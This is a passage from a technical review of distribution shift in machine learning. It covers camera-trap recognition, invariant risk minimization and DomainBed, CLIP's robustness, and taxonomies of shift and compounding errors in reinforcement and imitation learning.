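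Evidence for sensor shift is weaker. Some of the traps in Terra Incognita use infrared light at night and others a white flash, which changes the colours and contrast of an animal's coat. Cropping does not remove this difference, which may contribute to the remaining 11.4 points, along with differences in viewpoint, distance and vegetation. In StreamTrap, Jeon and colleagues found blurred, noisy or badly exposed pictures at 16 traps where the better recipe, trained on all periods, scored 5 to 10 points below the original model. They think training on such pictures misled the model. If so, poor image quality at a site lowered its score without any change of camera. At six other traps the model lost more than 10 points, which they attribute to differences between the training and test pictures, such as one set being mostly daytime and the other mostly night-time.

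StreamTrap shows that recognition can become harder while the camera stays in place, since the seasons, plants and animals in front of it change. Comparisons between sites are less informative. In Terra Incognita, Beery and colleagues list camera type and orientation, weather, clutter and the mix of species among the things that can differ between locations, and all of them can change at once. Reweighting the species or cropping the pictures can remove some of these differences, but neither can separate the effect of the camera from the effect of the location.

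Biologists could separate the effect of the camera from the effect of the site by mounting two camera models side by side at several sites and triggering both at the same moment, much as PairCams photographed each scene twice. A difference in accuracy between the two cameras at one site would then come almost entirely from the sensor, and a difference between sites for the same model would come from the place, the viewpoint and the animals.

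## Training on many domains: invariance penalties and broader data

A manufacturer who does not know which camera a customer will use has no pictures from that camera to adapt the model to, but may have labelled pictures from several others. One main approach is to make the model rely only on relations between picture and label that hold for every camera in the training data. The other is to make the training pictures so varied that a new camera adds little that is unfamiliar. On natural pictures, the first approach has rarely beaten ordinary training, although it can do much better when a shortcut learned in training reverses in the new pictures. Broader data has brought larger gains, but researchers disagree about how much of the gain comes from an ability to handle new kinds of picture.

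### Relations that hold in every domain

Developers usually pool their training pictures and shuffle them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) argues that shuffling destroys useful information. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass is strong but varies between countries, and a developer can see this only by keeping the two sets apart. The paper's method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), assumes that a relation that stays the same across varied training domains will also hold in a new one. The paper connects this to causation, since a mechanism that produces the label should keep working when other things change.

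The training objective follows from this premise in four steps:

1. Look for features of the picture that imply the same average label in every training domain.
2. For common losses such as squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier outputs exactly this average. The condition therefore means that one classifier, applied to the features, is the best possible in all the domains at once.
3. Features that contain no information can also meet the condition, so choose the ones that give the lowest total loss.
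4. Checking the condition directly would mean finding the best classifier for each domain again after every change to the features. Instead, multiply the model's output by a number s, fixed at 1, and measure how steeply each domain's loss changes with s. If the slope is zero, that domain would gain nothing from a slightly larger or smaller s.

The practical version of IRM minimizes

Σ Rₑ(f) + ρ · Σ (slope of Rₑ(s · f) at s = 1)², summed over the training domains e,

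where Rₑ is the risk in domain e and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. With ρ = 0 this is ordinary training.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 5 to 9 "high" and 0 to 4 "low", then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. Red goes with "high" and green with "low" in 80% of the pictures in one training domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% of the test pictures. The colour could stand for the tint of a phone that took most of the pictures of one class. The table gives the probability that the label is "high".

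| What the model knows about the picture | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is red | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| It looks like a 5 to 9 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| It looks like a 5 to 9 and is green | 43% | 25% | 96% |

Only a model that uses shape alone gives a stable answer. The effect of the penalty can be calculated by coding "high" and red as +1 and "low" and green as −1, and using half the squared error as the loss. The average product of colour and label is 0.6 in the first domain and 0.8 in the second. If a model outputs a times the colour, the slope of the loss with respect to a multiplier on that output, evaluated at 1, is therefore a² − 0.6a in the first domain and a² − 0.8a in the second. The best compromise is a = 0.7, which leaves slopes of +0.07 and −0.07. For shape, the average product is 0.5 in both domains, so a = 0.5 makes both slopes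 zero.

| Model | Training loss, both domains | Sum of squared slopes | Objective with ρ = 100 | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × colour | 0.51 | 0.0098 | 1.49 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 × shape | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Ordinary training selects the colour cue, but a ρ above about 25 reverses the choice. A model may also combine the two cues, but Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the best combination for the pooled training data still follows the colour whenever the cues conflict. It therefore misclassifies about 90% of the test pictures.

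In the experiment, an ordinary network scored 87.4% on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain, while IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. But the comparison gave IRM an advantage. Kamath and colleagues point out that the IRM network's settings were the ones that worked best when the test domain was included, whereas the ordinary network's settings were chosen arbitrarily.

The strongest argument for IRM is that it can extrapolate. A model that ignores colour does as well when the link between colour and label is reversed as when it is weaker. Alignment methods such as DANN and CORAL aim for a different kind of invariance, in which the features have the same distribution in every domain. IRM lets that distribution differ and constrains only how the features relate to the label.

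Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) also requires the developer to know which group each training picture belongs to, but it minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that this does little for a large network trained in the usual way, because the network fits every training picture and no group has any loss left to reduce. On the CelebA faces, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without group DRO. When they stopped training early, it was 88.3% with group DRO and 25.0% without. Average accuracy was 91.8% with early stopping and group DRO, compared with 94.8% for a fully trained ordinary network. Group DRO prepares a model for any new mix of the groups it was trained on, which does not include pictures from a camera missing from the training data.

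### Where the penalty fails

IRM needs training domains in which the relation between shortcuts and the label varies but the relation between useful features and the label stays constant. If a developer splits one camera's pictures at random, both halves have the same distribution, so every shortcut looks stable. Label shift can also change the relation between useful features and the label, so even shape can look unstable when two cameras photograph different mixes of objects.

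IRM's success also depends on the number of training domains. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed data in which some features have a stable relation to the label and others have an unstable one that varies by domain. If a picture is a linear mixture of these features, and the model's features are linear functions of the picture, IRM finds the best stable rule only when there are more training domains than unstable features.

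With too few cameras, an unstable feature can pass the test for invariance. Suppose that with one camera, a mug raises the tint by 0.6 on average and the grain by 0.8, a stapler lowers them by the same amounts, and the random variation around these averages is always the same. With a second camera, the two numbers are swapped. Tint and grain are both unstable, but their sum goes up by 1.4 for mugs with both cameras, so it passes the test. If a mug raised both by 0.8 with a third camera, the sum would fail. Real cameras can differ in far more than two ways, so pictures from five of them could easily be too few. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem also requires many domains when there are many features, although two were enough in their experiments on coloured digits.

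For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a model that incurs almost no invariance penalty. It uses only the stable features on almost all the training data, and behaves like an ordinarily trained model on all other inputs, where it also uses the unstable features. In a test domain far enough from the training domains, nearly all the inputs are of this second kind, so the model is almost always wrong if the link between the unstable features and the label has reversed. The proof shows that such a model exists and nearly minimizes the objective, but not that training would find it.

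The penalty can fail even in a small problem with many domains. It checks only whether scaling all the outputs together would reduce the loss in a domain, which is a weaker condition than the premise requires. Kamath and colleagues describe a case in which shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees 80% of the time in one domain and 75% in the other. A model can give large outputs when the cues agree and small ones when they conflict, balanced so that the slope of the loss with respect to scaling is exactly zero in both domains. The penalty therefore does not rule out this model, which has a lower training loss than a model that uses shape alone. But the model depends more on colour than one produced by ordinary training. In a test domain where colour agrees only 10% of the time, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for shape alone. More training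 domains of the same kind would not help, because the slope is zero in those too.

All three models in this example agree on the label for every picture, so they are equally accurate, and the failure is in their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on digits coloured in these proportions, IRM and ordinary training had about the same test loss.

### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

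Papers on domain generalization used to compare methods under different conditions, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed to compare them fairly. Both had also worked on IRM. The first version of DomainBed has seven collections of pictures:

- two versions of handwritten digits, one coloured and one rotated
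- PACS, which includes photographs, cartoons and sketches
- VLCS, made from four older photograph collections
- Office-Home, which has everyday objects in four styles, from clip art to photographs
- Terra Incognita, the camera-trap pictures
- DomainNet, a much larger collection in several styles

The researchers held out each domain in turn, trained on the others, and tested on the one held out. They tried each of nine methods with 20 randomly chosen combinations of settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

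There is then no obviously right way to choose among the 20 combinations without labelled target pictures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules. The first picks the settings with the best accuracy on held-out pictures from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that work best on the omitted domains. The third uses labelled pictures from the test domain, which a developer would not have, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat its results only as a reference. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

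| Method | All seven, chosen on training domains | All seven, chosen on omitted domains | All seven, chosen on test domain | Terra Incognita, chosen on training domains | Terra Incognita, chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 47.2 | 52.7 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 47.9 | 50.9 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 47.0 | 53.1 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 46.4 | 52.6 |
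| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 | 48.4 | 51.6 |

Under each rule, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the collections, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, careful tuning, and standard image alterations such as random crops and colour changes. They note that other methods might benefit from the same improvements, so their results don't rule out a better method.

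On the camera traps, how the settings were chosen mattered more than the training method. Choosing them with labelled pictures from the new location, rather than with pictures from the training domains, raised the score of ordinary training by 5.5 points. When the training domains were used to choose settings, the best of the nine methods scored 3.2 points higher than the worst. A developer may therefore gain more from labelling a few hundred pictures from the new camera, and using them only to choose among finished models, than from switching to a special training method.

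### When the shortcut reverses

Invariance did much better in a study of text, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* by Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026). They planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions in three ways: they inserted words that usually matched the label, made a hidden variable influence both the label and the inserted words, or kept mostly texts in which an existing feature matched the label. The strength of the shortcut differed between two training domains, and they reversed the shortcut in the test.

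IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of text and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The largest gain was on film descriptions with inserted words, where ordinary training got 14.7% of the test texts right and IRM got 72.8%. On texts like the training ones, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate because it gives up a clue that still works there.

These figures give a rough estimate of when IRM improves overall accuracy. Suppose that, in use, some texts resemble the training texts and the rest have the shortcut reversed. For film descriptions with inserted words, IRM loses 2.2 points on texts that resemble the training texts and gains 58.1 on the reversed ones, so its overall accuracy is higher if more than about 4% of the texts are reversed. For news articles with the third kind of shortcut, it loses 4.5 points and gains 8.0, so more than 36% of the texts have to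 be reversed.

Grunenwald and colleagues also used a shortcut they had not added themselves, the link between gender and profession in online biographies. They chose the training biographies so that gender matched the profession's typical pattern in 99% of one domain and 80% of the other, then reversed the pattern in the test. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy rose from 43.4% with ordinary training to 78.8% with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, it rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly worse than guessing.

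A stronger penalty isn't always better. In film reviews with an actor's name added as a clue to the verdict, a strong penalty raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1% when the name was misleading, but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.6% on reviews without an added name. A weaker penalty gave slightly better overall accuracy than ordinary training.

Several differences explain how IRM could win here but gain nothing in DomainBed. Grunenwald and colleagues made the shortcut vary between the training domains and then reversed it, which is the situation IRM is designed for. In DomainBed, only the coloured digits are built this way. A sketch of a dog looks different from a photograph of one, but the training pictures need not contain a strong clue that points to the wrong class in the test. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly argue that most of the leading benchmarks do not make shortcuts harmful. Arjovsky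 and colleagues had themselves suggested that ordinary training has a good chance of working when people label pictures by looking at them, because the relation between picture and label is then often stable.

IRM's benefit also depends on how its settings are chosen. On DomainBed's coloured digits, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% when the settings were chosen using labelled test pictures. When they were chosen using held-out pictures from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. Those held-out pictures contain the same shortcut as the training pictures, so choosing settings by accuracy on them favours a weak penalty. A developer who doesn't already suspect a shortcut could therefore apply IRM and then choose settings that remove its benefit.

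Grunenwald and colleagues also trained only a single linear layer on top of a fixed language model, whereas DomainBed trains whole networks. Their setup is closer to the linear case, where the theory is more favourable to IRM. A whole network has more ways to satisfy the penalty without becoming robust. The results of Grunenwald and colleagues are strong evidence that the penalty can remove an unstable shortcut from fixed features, but weaker evidence about training a complete recognizer on pictures from several cameras.

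*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) describes a later approach that needs no separate training domains. It uses a small set of picture pairs, often less than 3% of the training data. The two pictures in each pair differ only in the shortcut, such as the same digit in red and in green. Each round of training has two steps. The first adjusts the network so that it describes both pictures of a pair in the same way, while keeping pictures of different classes apart. The second is an ordinary step towards correct labels. If the network still gives different labels to the two pictures in too many pairs, the method scales the second step relative to the first.

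Surner and colleagues tested this method on digits, birds and faces, but it would also suit a change of camera well. Pairs of photographs that differ only in gender or background are hard to take, so Surner and colleagues suggest using generative AI to make some of them. Two cameras placed side by side produce matched pairs directly. However, the developer must know in advance which difference to remove, whereas IRM is meant to identify it.

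### Adding variety in software

Training on broader data requires no theory about which relations are stable. If mugs and staplers both appear in pictures from hundreds of cameras, the traces of any one camera are unlikely to correlate with one class, and a new camera will probably resemble some of the old ones. It also works with ordinary training methods.

The easiest way to add variety is to alter existing pictures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this as removing features, because a network that has to give a picture the same label in many different tints can't rely on the tint. Two well-known methods go beyond crops and colour changes. AugMix applies several short chains of simple operations to a picture, such as rotating it or reducing the number of colours, and blends the results with the original. It also penalizes the network for giving different answers to different versions of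 the same picture. DeepAugment takes another network, one built to reproduce or enlarge pictures, randomly changes its parameters, and passes each picture through it to produce distortions that nobody designed.

These alterations help most when texture or fine detail changes, as in paintings or blurred photographs. Tests on Google StreetView pictures of storefronts, in which a network had to name the type of business, measured the effect of a changed camera separately from other changes. The network did only slightly worse on pictures from an older camera than on those from the camera it was trained on, so the alterations had little room to help. It did much worse on storefronts in a country missing from the training data, and the alterations did not solve that problem because they can't add another country's signs and building styles.

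The storefront result is consistent with laboratory experiments in which changing the device caused small losses. Altered pictures also failed to help with the badly exposed photographs in ImageNet-ES, where the losses were large. To help, the alterations must resemble the new camera's effects, and a developer who knows those effects well enough to imitate them might do better to collect some real pictures.

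### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

In 2021, CLIP's results showed that training on broader real data might make models more robust to distribution shift. Ordinary ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP also has high effective robustness on sketches, artistic renditions, and objects photographed from unusual angles against unusual backgrounds.

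CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways. It learned from 400 million pictures with captions. It was trained with a contrastive loss, which means it had to match a batch of pictures with a batch of captions. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with short descriptions of the possible classes, such as "a photo of a mug". *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) investigates which of these differences makes CLIP robust.

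| Possible cause | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training pictures | In earlier studies, training on a random part of the same data lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged | Not a direct cause |
| Captions during training | Models trained with captions and with class labels on the same pictures were about equally robust | Little or no effect |
| Descriptions used to classify | Separate experiments | Little or no effect |
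| Contrastive loss | Separate experiments | Little or no effect |
| Which pictures are in the training data | Large gains occurred only when the source of the pictures changed | Main cause |

Fang and colleagues tested the effect of captions, which required pictures with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 of them. They trained one network on these texts with CLIP's method, and another of the same design on the class labels. Both followed roughly the same line as other ImageNet models, so captions alone did not raise effective robustness.

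They also ran the reverse experiment, using 15 million captioned pictures from YFCC, the Flickr collection. They first trained a network on the pictures alone. Then they searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes and used the matches as ordinary labels. This method used no language model, but its accuracy was similar to that of CLIP's method on the same collection. Captions still matter indirectly, since they let developers train on a huge variety of pictures that nobody has labelled consistently.

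In the experiment with recovered captions, the best caption-trained model had less than half of ImageNet's pictures to learn from, and it was right on only 31.5% of ImageNet's test pictures and 24.0% of ImageNetV2's. The experiment may therefore have missed an effect of captions that appears only in much larger and more accurate models. The YFCC experiment makes this less likely, but it too is far smaller than CLIP's training.

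"Diverse data" also doesn't specify which kind of diversity matters, and none of the test sets isolates a change of camera. Training on varied pictures doesn't remove camera traces from a model. Image–text encoders such as CLIP generally retained more of them than other encoders did. Broad data can make these traces less useful for predicting the class in the original training data, but a developer who then trains a classifier on a narrow collection can recreate the shortcut.

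### New kinds of picture, or familiar ones?

Test sets of sketches and renditions were meant to test networks on images unlike the ImageNet photographs they were trained on. The web contains many sketches, so CLIP may do well on them simply because it trained on similar ones.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this explanation in 2023. They started from LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, and removed the pictures that resembled the test pictures more closely than anything in ImageNet did. Then they trained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so most of CLIP's robustness could not be explained by close matches to the test pictures.

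In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran a stricter test and reached a less favourable conclusion. This time they separated natural photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings, and trained CLIP only on the photographs. It did much worse on renditions than a model trained on both. They concluded that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new domains comes from examples of those domains in its training data.

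The two results are compatible. Removing the closest match to a sketch of a dog still leaves thousands of sketches of other things, from which a network can learn how sketches differ from photographs. Removing every sketch leaves it no examples to learn this from. CLIP therefore seems able to handle new pictures that combine a style and an object from its training data, but much less able to handle a style missing from that data.

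This distinction matters to a manufacturer only if the new camera is unusual. A model that handles webcam pictures because its training data included many webcams will still work with a webcam. An infrared camera or a new type of sensor is more like a style missing from the training data, so success on ordinary web pictures is weak evidence that the model will work with it. A direct test would be to remove every picture taken by one type of device from the training data, retrain the model, and try it with that device.

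Developers can also lose the benefit of broad data when they adapt a model to their own task. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost continuously as a model trained on broad data received further training on a narrower dataset. Ordinary retraining on a camera trap's own past pictures also made BioCLIP 2 less accurate. A developer who retrains a model on a few hundred labelled pictures from a new camera should therefore compare it with the original on pictures left out of the retraining, preferably from more than one camera.

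## How distribution shift is defined in reinforcement learning

An agent's actions affect the pictures it receives next, so its data can change for more reasons than a recognizer's. For example, a robot that learned to fetch mugs with one camera will receive different pictures if someone replaces the camera, waxes the floor so that the wheels slip, or starts the robot in another room. Its pictures will also change if it takes a wrong turn or if further training teaches it a better route, even though nothing around it has changed.

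Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for several different things in reinforcement learning. *CROP* (Altmann, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a grid maze whose layout differs between training and test. In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of another policy's behaviour, it often means that the learned policy reaches situations that the record barely covers. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) objects that such a broad label hides what a method can do, since developers may call their method robust to distribution shift after testing only one or two kinds of change.

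### One step of interaction

Wibowo and colleagues start from the five quantities in a single step: the state s, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r. Their joint distribution factors as

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

The last two factors leave out o, on the assumption that the picture affects the world only through the robot's action. The factor p(s) counts as a separate source of shift only at the start of an episode (one run of the task), because every later state results from earlier steps.

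A distribution shift is a change in at least one of the five mechanisms that produce these quantities. If obstacles always move one cell per step, their movement causes no shift, however much the pictures vary, but a new rule for their movement would be a shift. Learning constantly changes the policy, but Wibowo and colleagues do not count this as a shift. For the policy, they count only changes in how a machine carries it out.

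| Component | Example for the robot | Nearest supervised counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state, p(s₀) | The mugs start on another shelf | Population shift, a change in which scenes occur |
| Observation mechanism, p(o \| s) | A new or moved camera | Acquisition shift, a change in how a scene becomes a picture |
| Policy implementation, p(a \| s, o) | A cheaper chip rounds the network's numbers | None in the data, though rounding can also alter a classifier |
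| Transition dynamics, p(s′ \| s, a) | A more slippery floor | None, because a label does not affect the next picture |
| Reward, p(r \| s, a, s′) | The owner now wants mugs in the dishwasher | Loosely, concept shift |

A changed camera changes p(o | s), whether through a sensor shift or a viewpoint shift. Like the dim camera that confused red and brown mugs, it can change the right response to a given picture. If someone knocks the camera sideways, a mug in the middle of the picture is no longer straight ahead of the robot, and a policy that reaches straight ahead will miss it.

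Wibowo and colleagues also record when the change happens. A developer might replace the camera between training and use, or someone might knock it while the robot is working and still learning. The same component changes in both cases, but in the second the developer can also measure how well the robot recovers.

One study tested three standard learning methods in a simulated grid, changing one component after 250 of 400 episodes. It scored each method from 0 to 1 on its performance and recovery. When the obstacles began to move, DQN scored 0.84 and A2C 0.45. When the agent began to start from a different side, DQN scored 0.45 and A2C 0.72. Each condition had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so smaller differences mean little. But the reversal between DQN and A2C is large enough to support the study's view that a claim of robustness should name the component that changed.

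### A mirrored camera

The definition compares states as well as observations, and Wibowo and colleagues use a mirrored camera to show why. An agent can be on the left or the right. At first, 70% of episodes begin on the left and the camera is accurate. Later, only 30% begin there, but the camera shows a mirror image, so 70% of episodes still appear to begin on the left even though the distribution of states has changed.

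| Where the agent starts | What the camera shows | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | "Left" | 0.7 | 0 |
| Left | "Right" | 0 | 0.3 |
| Right | "Left" | 0 | 0.7 |
| Right | "Right" | 0.3 | 0 |

The initial state and the observation mechanism have both changed, but the first picture shows "left" with probability 0.7 in both domains. The shift therefore could not be detected from first pictures alone, however many were collected, and any distance between the domains computed from them would be zero.

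The difference appears once the agent moves. Suppose it sees "left" and moves right, and a wall stops it from going any further than the right-hand side. With the true camera, it was on the left, so it moves to the right-hand side and then sees "right". With the mirrored camera, it was already on the right, so it hits the wall and still sees "left".

That result isn't enough to identify the fault, however. An agent with an unmirrored camera and the old starting probabilities would see the same pictures if left and right were swapped in its motors. Rewards could distinguish the two faults. If the agent earns a reward for being on the real left, it sees "right" when the reward arrives if the camera is mirrored, but "left" if the motors are swapped. Wibowo and colleagues leave the general problem of identifying the changed component to future work.

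### Shift that the agent causes

An agent can see unfamiliar pictures even if all five mechanisms stay the same. This problem is best understood in imitation learning, where an agent learns from a record of an expert's actions instead of from rewards. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning in which the input is what the expert saw and the label is what the expert did.

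A person might steer a robot down the middle of a corridor many times to provide training data for a cloned policy. The policy copies the person well in the middle, but a small steering error takes the robot towards a wall, where the policy has little or no training data. The policy is more likely to make another error there, which takes the robot still further from familiar situations.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the average probability per step that the policy departs from the expert's action in situations the expert encounters. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and J is the expected total cost, then

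J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

At each of T steps, the policy leaves the expert's path with probability at most ε, so the probability that it ever leaves is at most Tε. Once it has left, the remaining steps can add at most T to the cost, so the expected extra cost is at most T²ε. The bound is tight, meaning that in some tasks the extra cost does grow this fast.

For example, a robot with a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each of 200 steps finishes without one in 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% of runs. On average, it loses 114 of the 200 steps, whereas a classifier with the same error rate would mislabel only two of 200 separate pictures. The bound T²ε is uninformative here because it equals 400, and the robot cannot lose more than 200 steps. With a 0.1% chance per step, the bound is 40 and the average loss is 19 steps. Doubling the task's length then raises the average loss to 71 steps, almost four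 times as many.

A camera change that looks minor in a test of single pictures could therefore make a long task fail much more often. If a new camera raised the chance of an unrecoverable mistake from 0.1% to 1% per step, the share of correct actions on the expert's path would fall only from 99.9% to 99%, but the success rate over 200 steps would fall from 82% to 13%.

Many mistakes are recoverable, which makes the outlook better. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved that the extra cost is at most uTε if one wrong action adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 5, T = 200 and ε = 1%, the limit is 10 steps. But ε is now the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches, which the expert's demonstrations may not cover. Their method, DAgger, collects the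 missing data:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) relates compounding errors to covariate shift. The agent meets different states than the expert did, but the expert's action in each state stays the same. In ordinary covariate shift the target distribution is fixed, but here it changes whenever the policy does, so importance weights computed for one version of the policy would be wrong for the next.

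More recent theory is also more favourable to behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied training with cross-entropy, assuming that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, that one policy is used at every step, and that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. The number of demonstrations needed then grows in proportion to T instead of T². The inequality with T²ε still holds, but their proof limits how far the learner's behaviour over a whole run can differ from the expert's, instead of limiting the error per step and multiplying. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert, as a share of the possible reward, did not widen with longer tasks. But the theory assumes that the learner acts in the same environment as the expert, so it offers no guarantee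 with a new camera.

Wibowo and colleagues do not count these self-caused changes as distribution shift, because no mechanism has changed. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. DAgger can supply training data for a robot that drifts towards walls, but expert advice cannot restore detail that a poor camera fails to record.

### Training contexts and test contexts

Much research on generalization in reinforcement learning uses a contextual Markov decision process. Each episode has a context c, such as a floor plan or the height of the camera, that stays fixed throughout. Researchers train the agent in some contexts and test it in others. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk et al., 2021) calls this class of problems zero-shot policy transfer. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no time to adapt to the test contexts (*The Role of Diverse Replay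 for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). The problem resembles domain generalization, with contexts in place of domains.

A context can affect any part of the environment. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), the context changes only the physics, such as gravity or friction. Kirk and colleagues mention a version in which the context changes only the observation function, as a changed camera does.

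An agent can be tested in new contexts without a distribution shift. If a developer mounts cameras at random heights between 1 and 1.5 metres for both training and testing, the test heights are new but come from the same distribution, so the test works like a held-out test set. If all the test cameras are 2 metres up, the distribution has shifted and the agent must extrapolate. A test can also combine the two, for instance by keeping the heights within the training range while using angles outside it.

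One possible remedy is to tell the agent its context. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) suggests that this can help an agent infer what it cannot observe. But *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which it did not always work better than just training the agent in varied contexts.

### When a visible world is partly hidden

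Learning the best policy for the training contexts can be a mistake even if the test contexts come from the same distribution. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. With enough practice it reads every training map perfectly, so following the map is the best policy in the training zoos. But if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, peeking is the better policy in new zoos.

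The map shows exactly where the otters are, so the problem is fully observable. But if a robot is unsure how to read the map, the otters' location is in effect hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues formalize this by assigning a probability to each environment that fits the training data. Every episode takes place in one of these environments, and the agent doesn't know which, so the problem is partially observable even if each environment is fully observable. If the probabilities are right, a policy's expected return in this combined problem equals its expected return in the test.

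The best policy may then need memory. In another of their examples, an agent guesses the label of a picture until it guesses correctly, and loses one point for each wrong guess. Suppose its training data justify a 60% probability of "mug", 30% of "stapler" and 10% of "lamp".

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "mug" | No limit, because the agent never succeeds in 40% of episodes |
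| Guess at random each time, with the best fixed probabilities (47%, 33% and 19%) | 1.7 |
| Guess "mug", then "stapler", then "lamp" | 0.5 |

An ordinary classifier gets one guess, so it only needs to choose the most likely label, such as "mug". Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN on pictures of clothing in a task that allowed repeated guesses, and on new pictures it repeated the same wrong guess. A version that ruled out guesses that had been wrong did better on new pictures, although the two did equally well on the training pictures.

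Ghosh and colleagues also proposed a practical method, LEEP, which trains several policies on overlapping samples of the training contexts and penalizes each one for departing from a combination of them all. They tested it with four policies on four video games, using 200 training levels of each. They chose these games because earlier methods had done much worse on new levels than on training levels. LEEP beat a standard method on new levels of three games and matched it on the fourth. In the maze game, training several policies without the penalty also helped, but less. Four policies are a crude approximation of all the environments that fit the data, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, so these results test the theory only loosely.

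A robot with an unfamiliar camera might test it by moving its arm and watching how the picture changes before reaching for a mug. This could reveal that the picture is mirrored. With a camera the robot already knew, the test would only waste time, so training with one fixed camera would discourage it.

### Where the taxonomies disagree

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of learning methods and tests, sorts shifts by six sources: dynamics, observation, action, reward or cost, latency, and semantic shift. Semantic shift covers changes in the appearance of a scene or in task-relevant objects and goals. The same event can fall under quite different headings in the two taxonomies.

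| Change | Wibowo and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Observation mechanism | Observation |
| A moved camera | Observation mechanism | Semantic |
| A new background colour | Initial state | Semantic |
| Noise added to the motor command | Transition dynamics | Action |
| Late pictures or late movements | No separate category | Latency |
| Rounding in the policy's network | Policy implementation | No separate category |

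Neither taxonomy separates sensor shift from viewpoint shift. Wibowo and colleagues put both under the observation mechanism, while Chen and colleagues put noise under observation but blur and camera position under semantic shift. A method that is robust to "observation shift" in Chen and colleagues' tests may therefore have been tested only on noisy measurements.

Some of the disagreement depends on what counts as part of the state. Wibowo and colleagues include the colours of the scene, so a new background changes the initial state. If the state contained only the positions of objects, the new background would change p(o | s) instead. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* uses a contextual formulation in which the context is part of the state. A developer who treats the choice of camera as a context could then describe a new camera as an initial-state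 shift, with p(o | s) unchanged.

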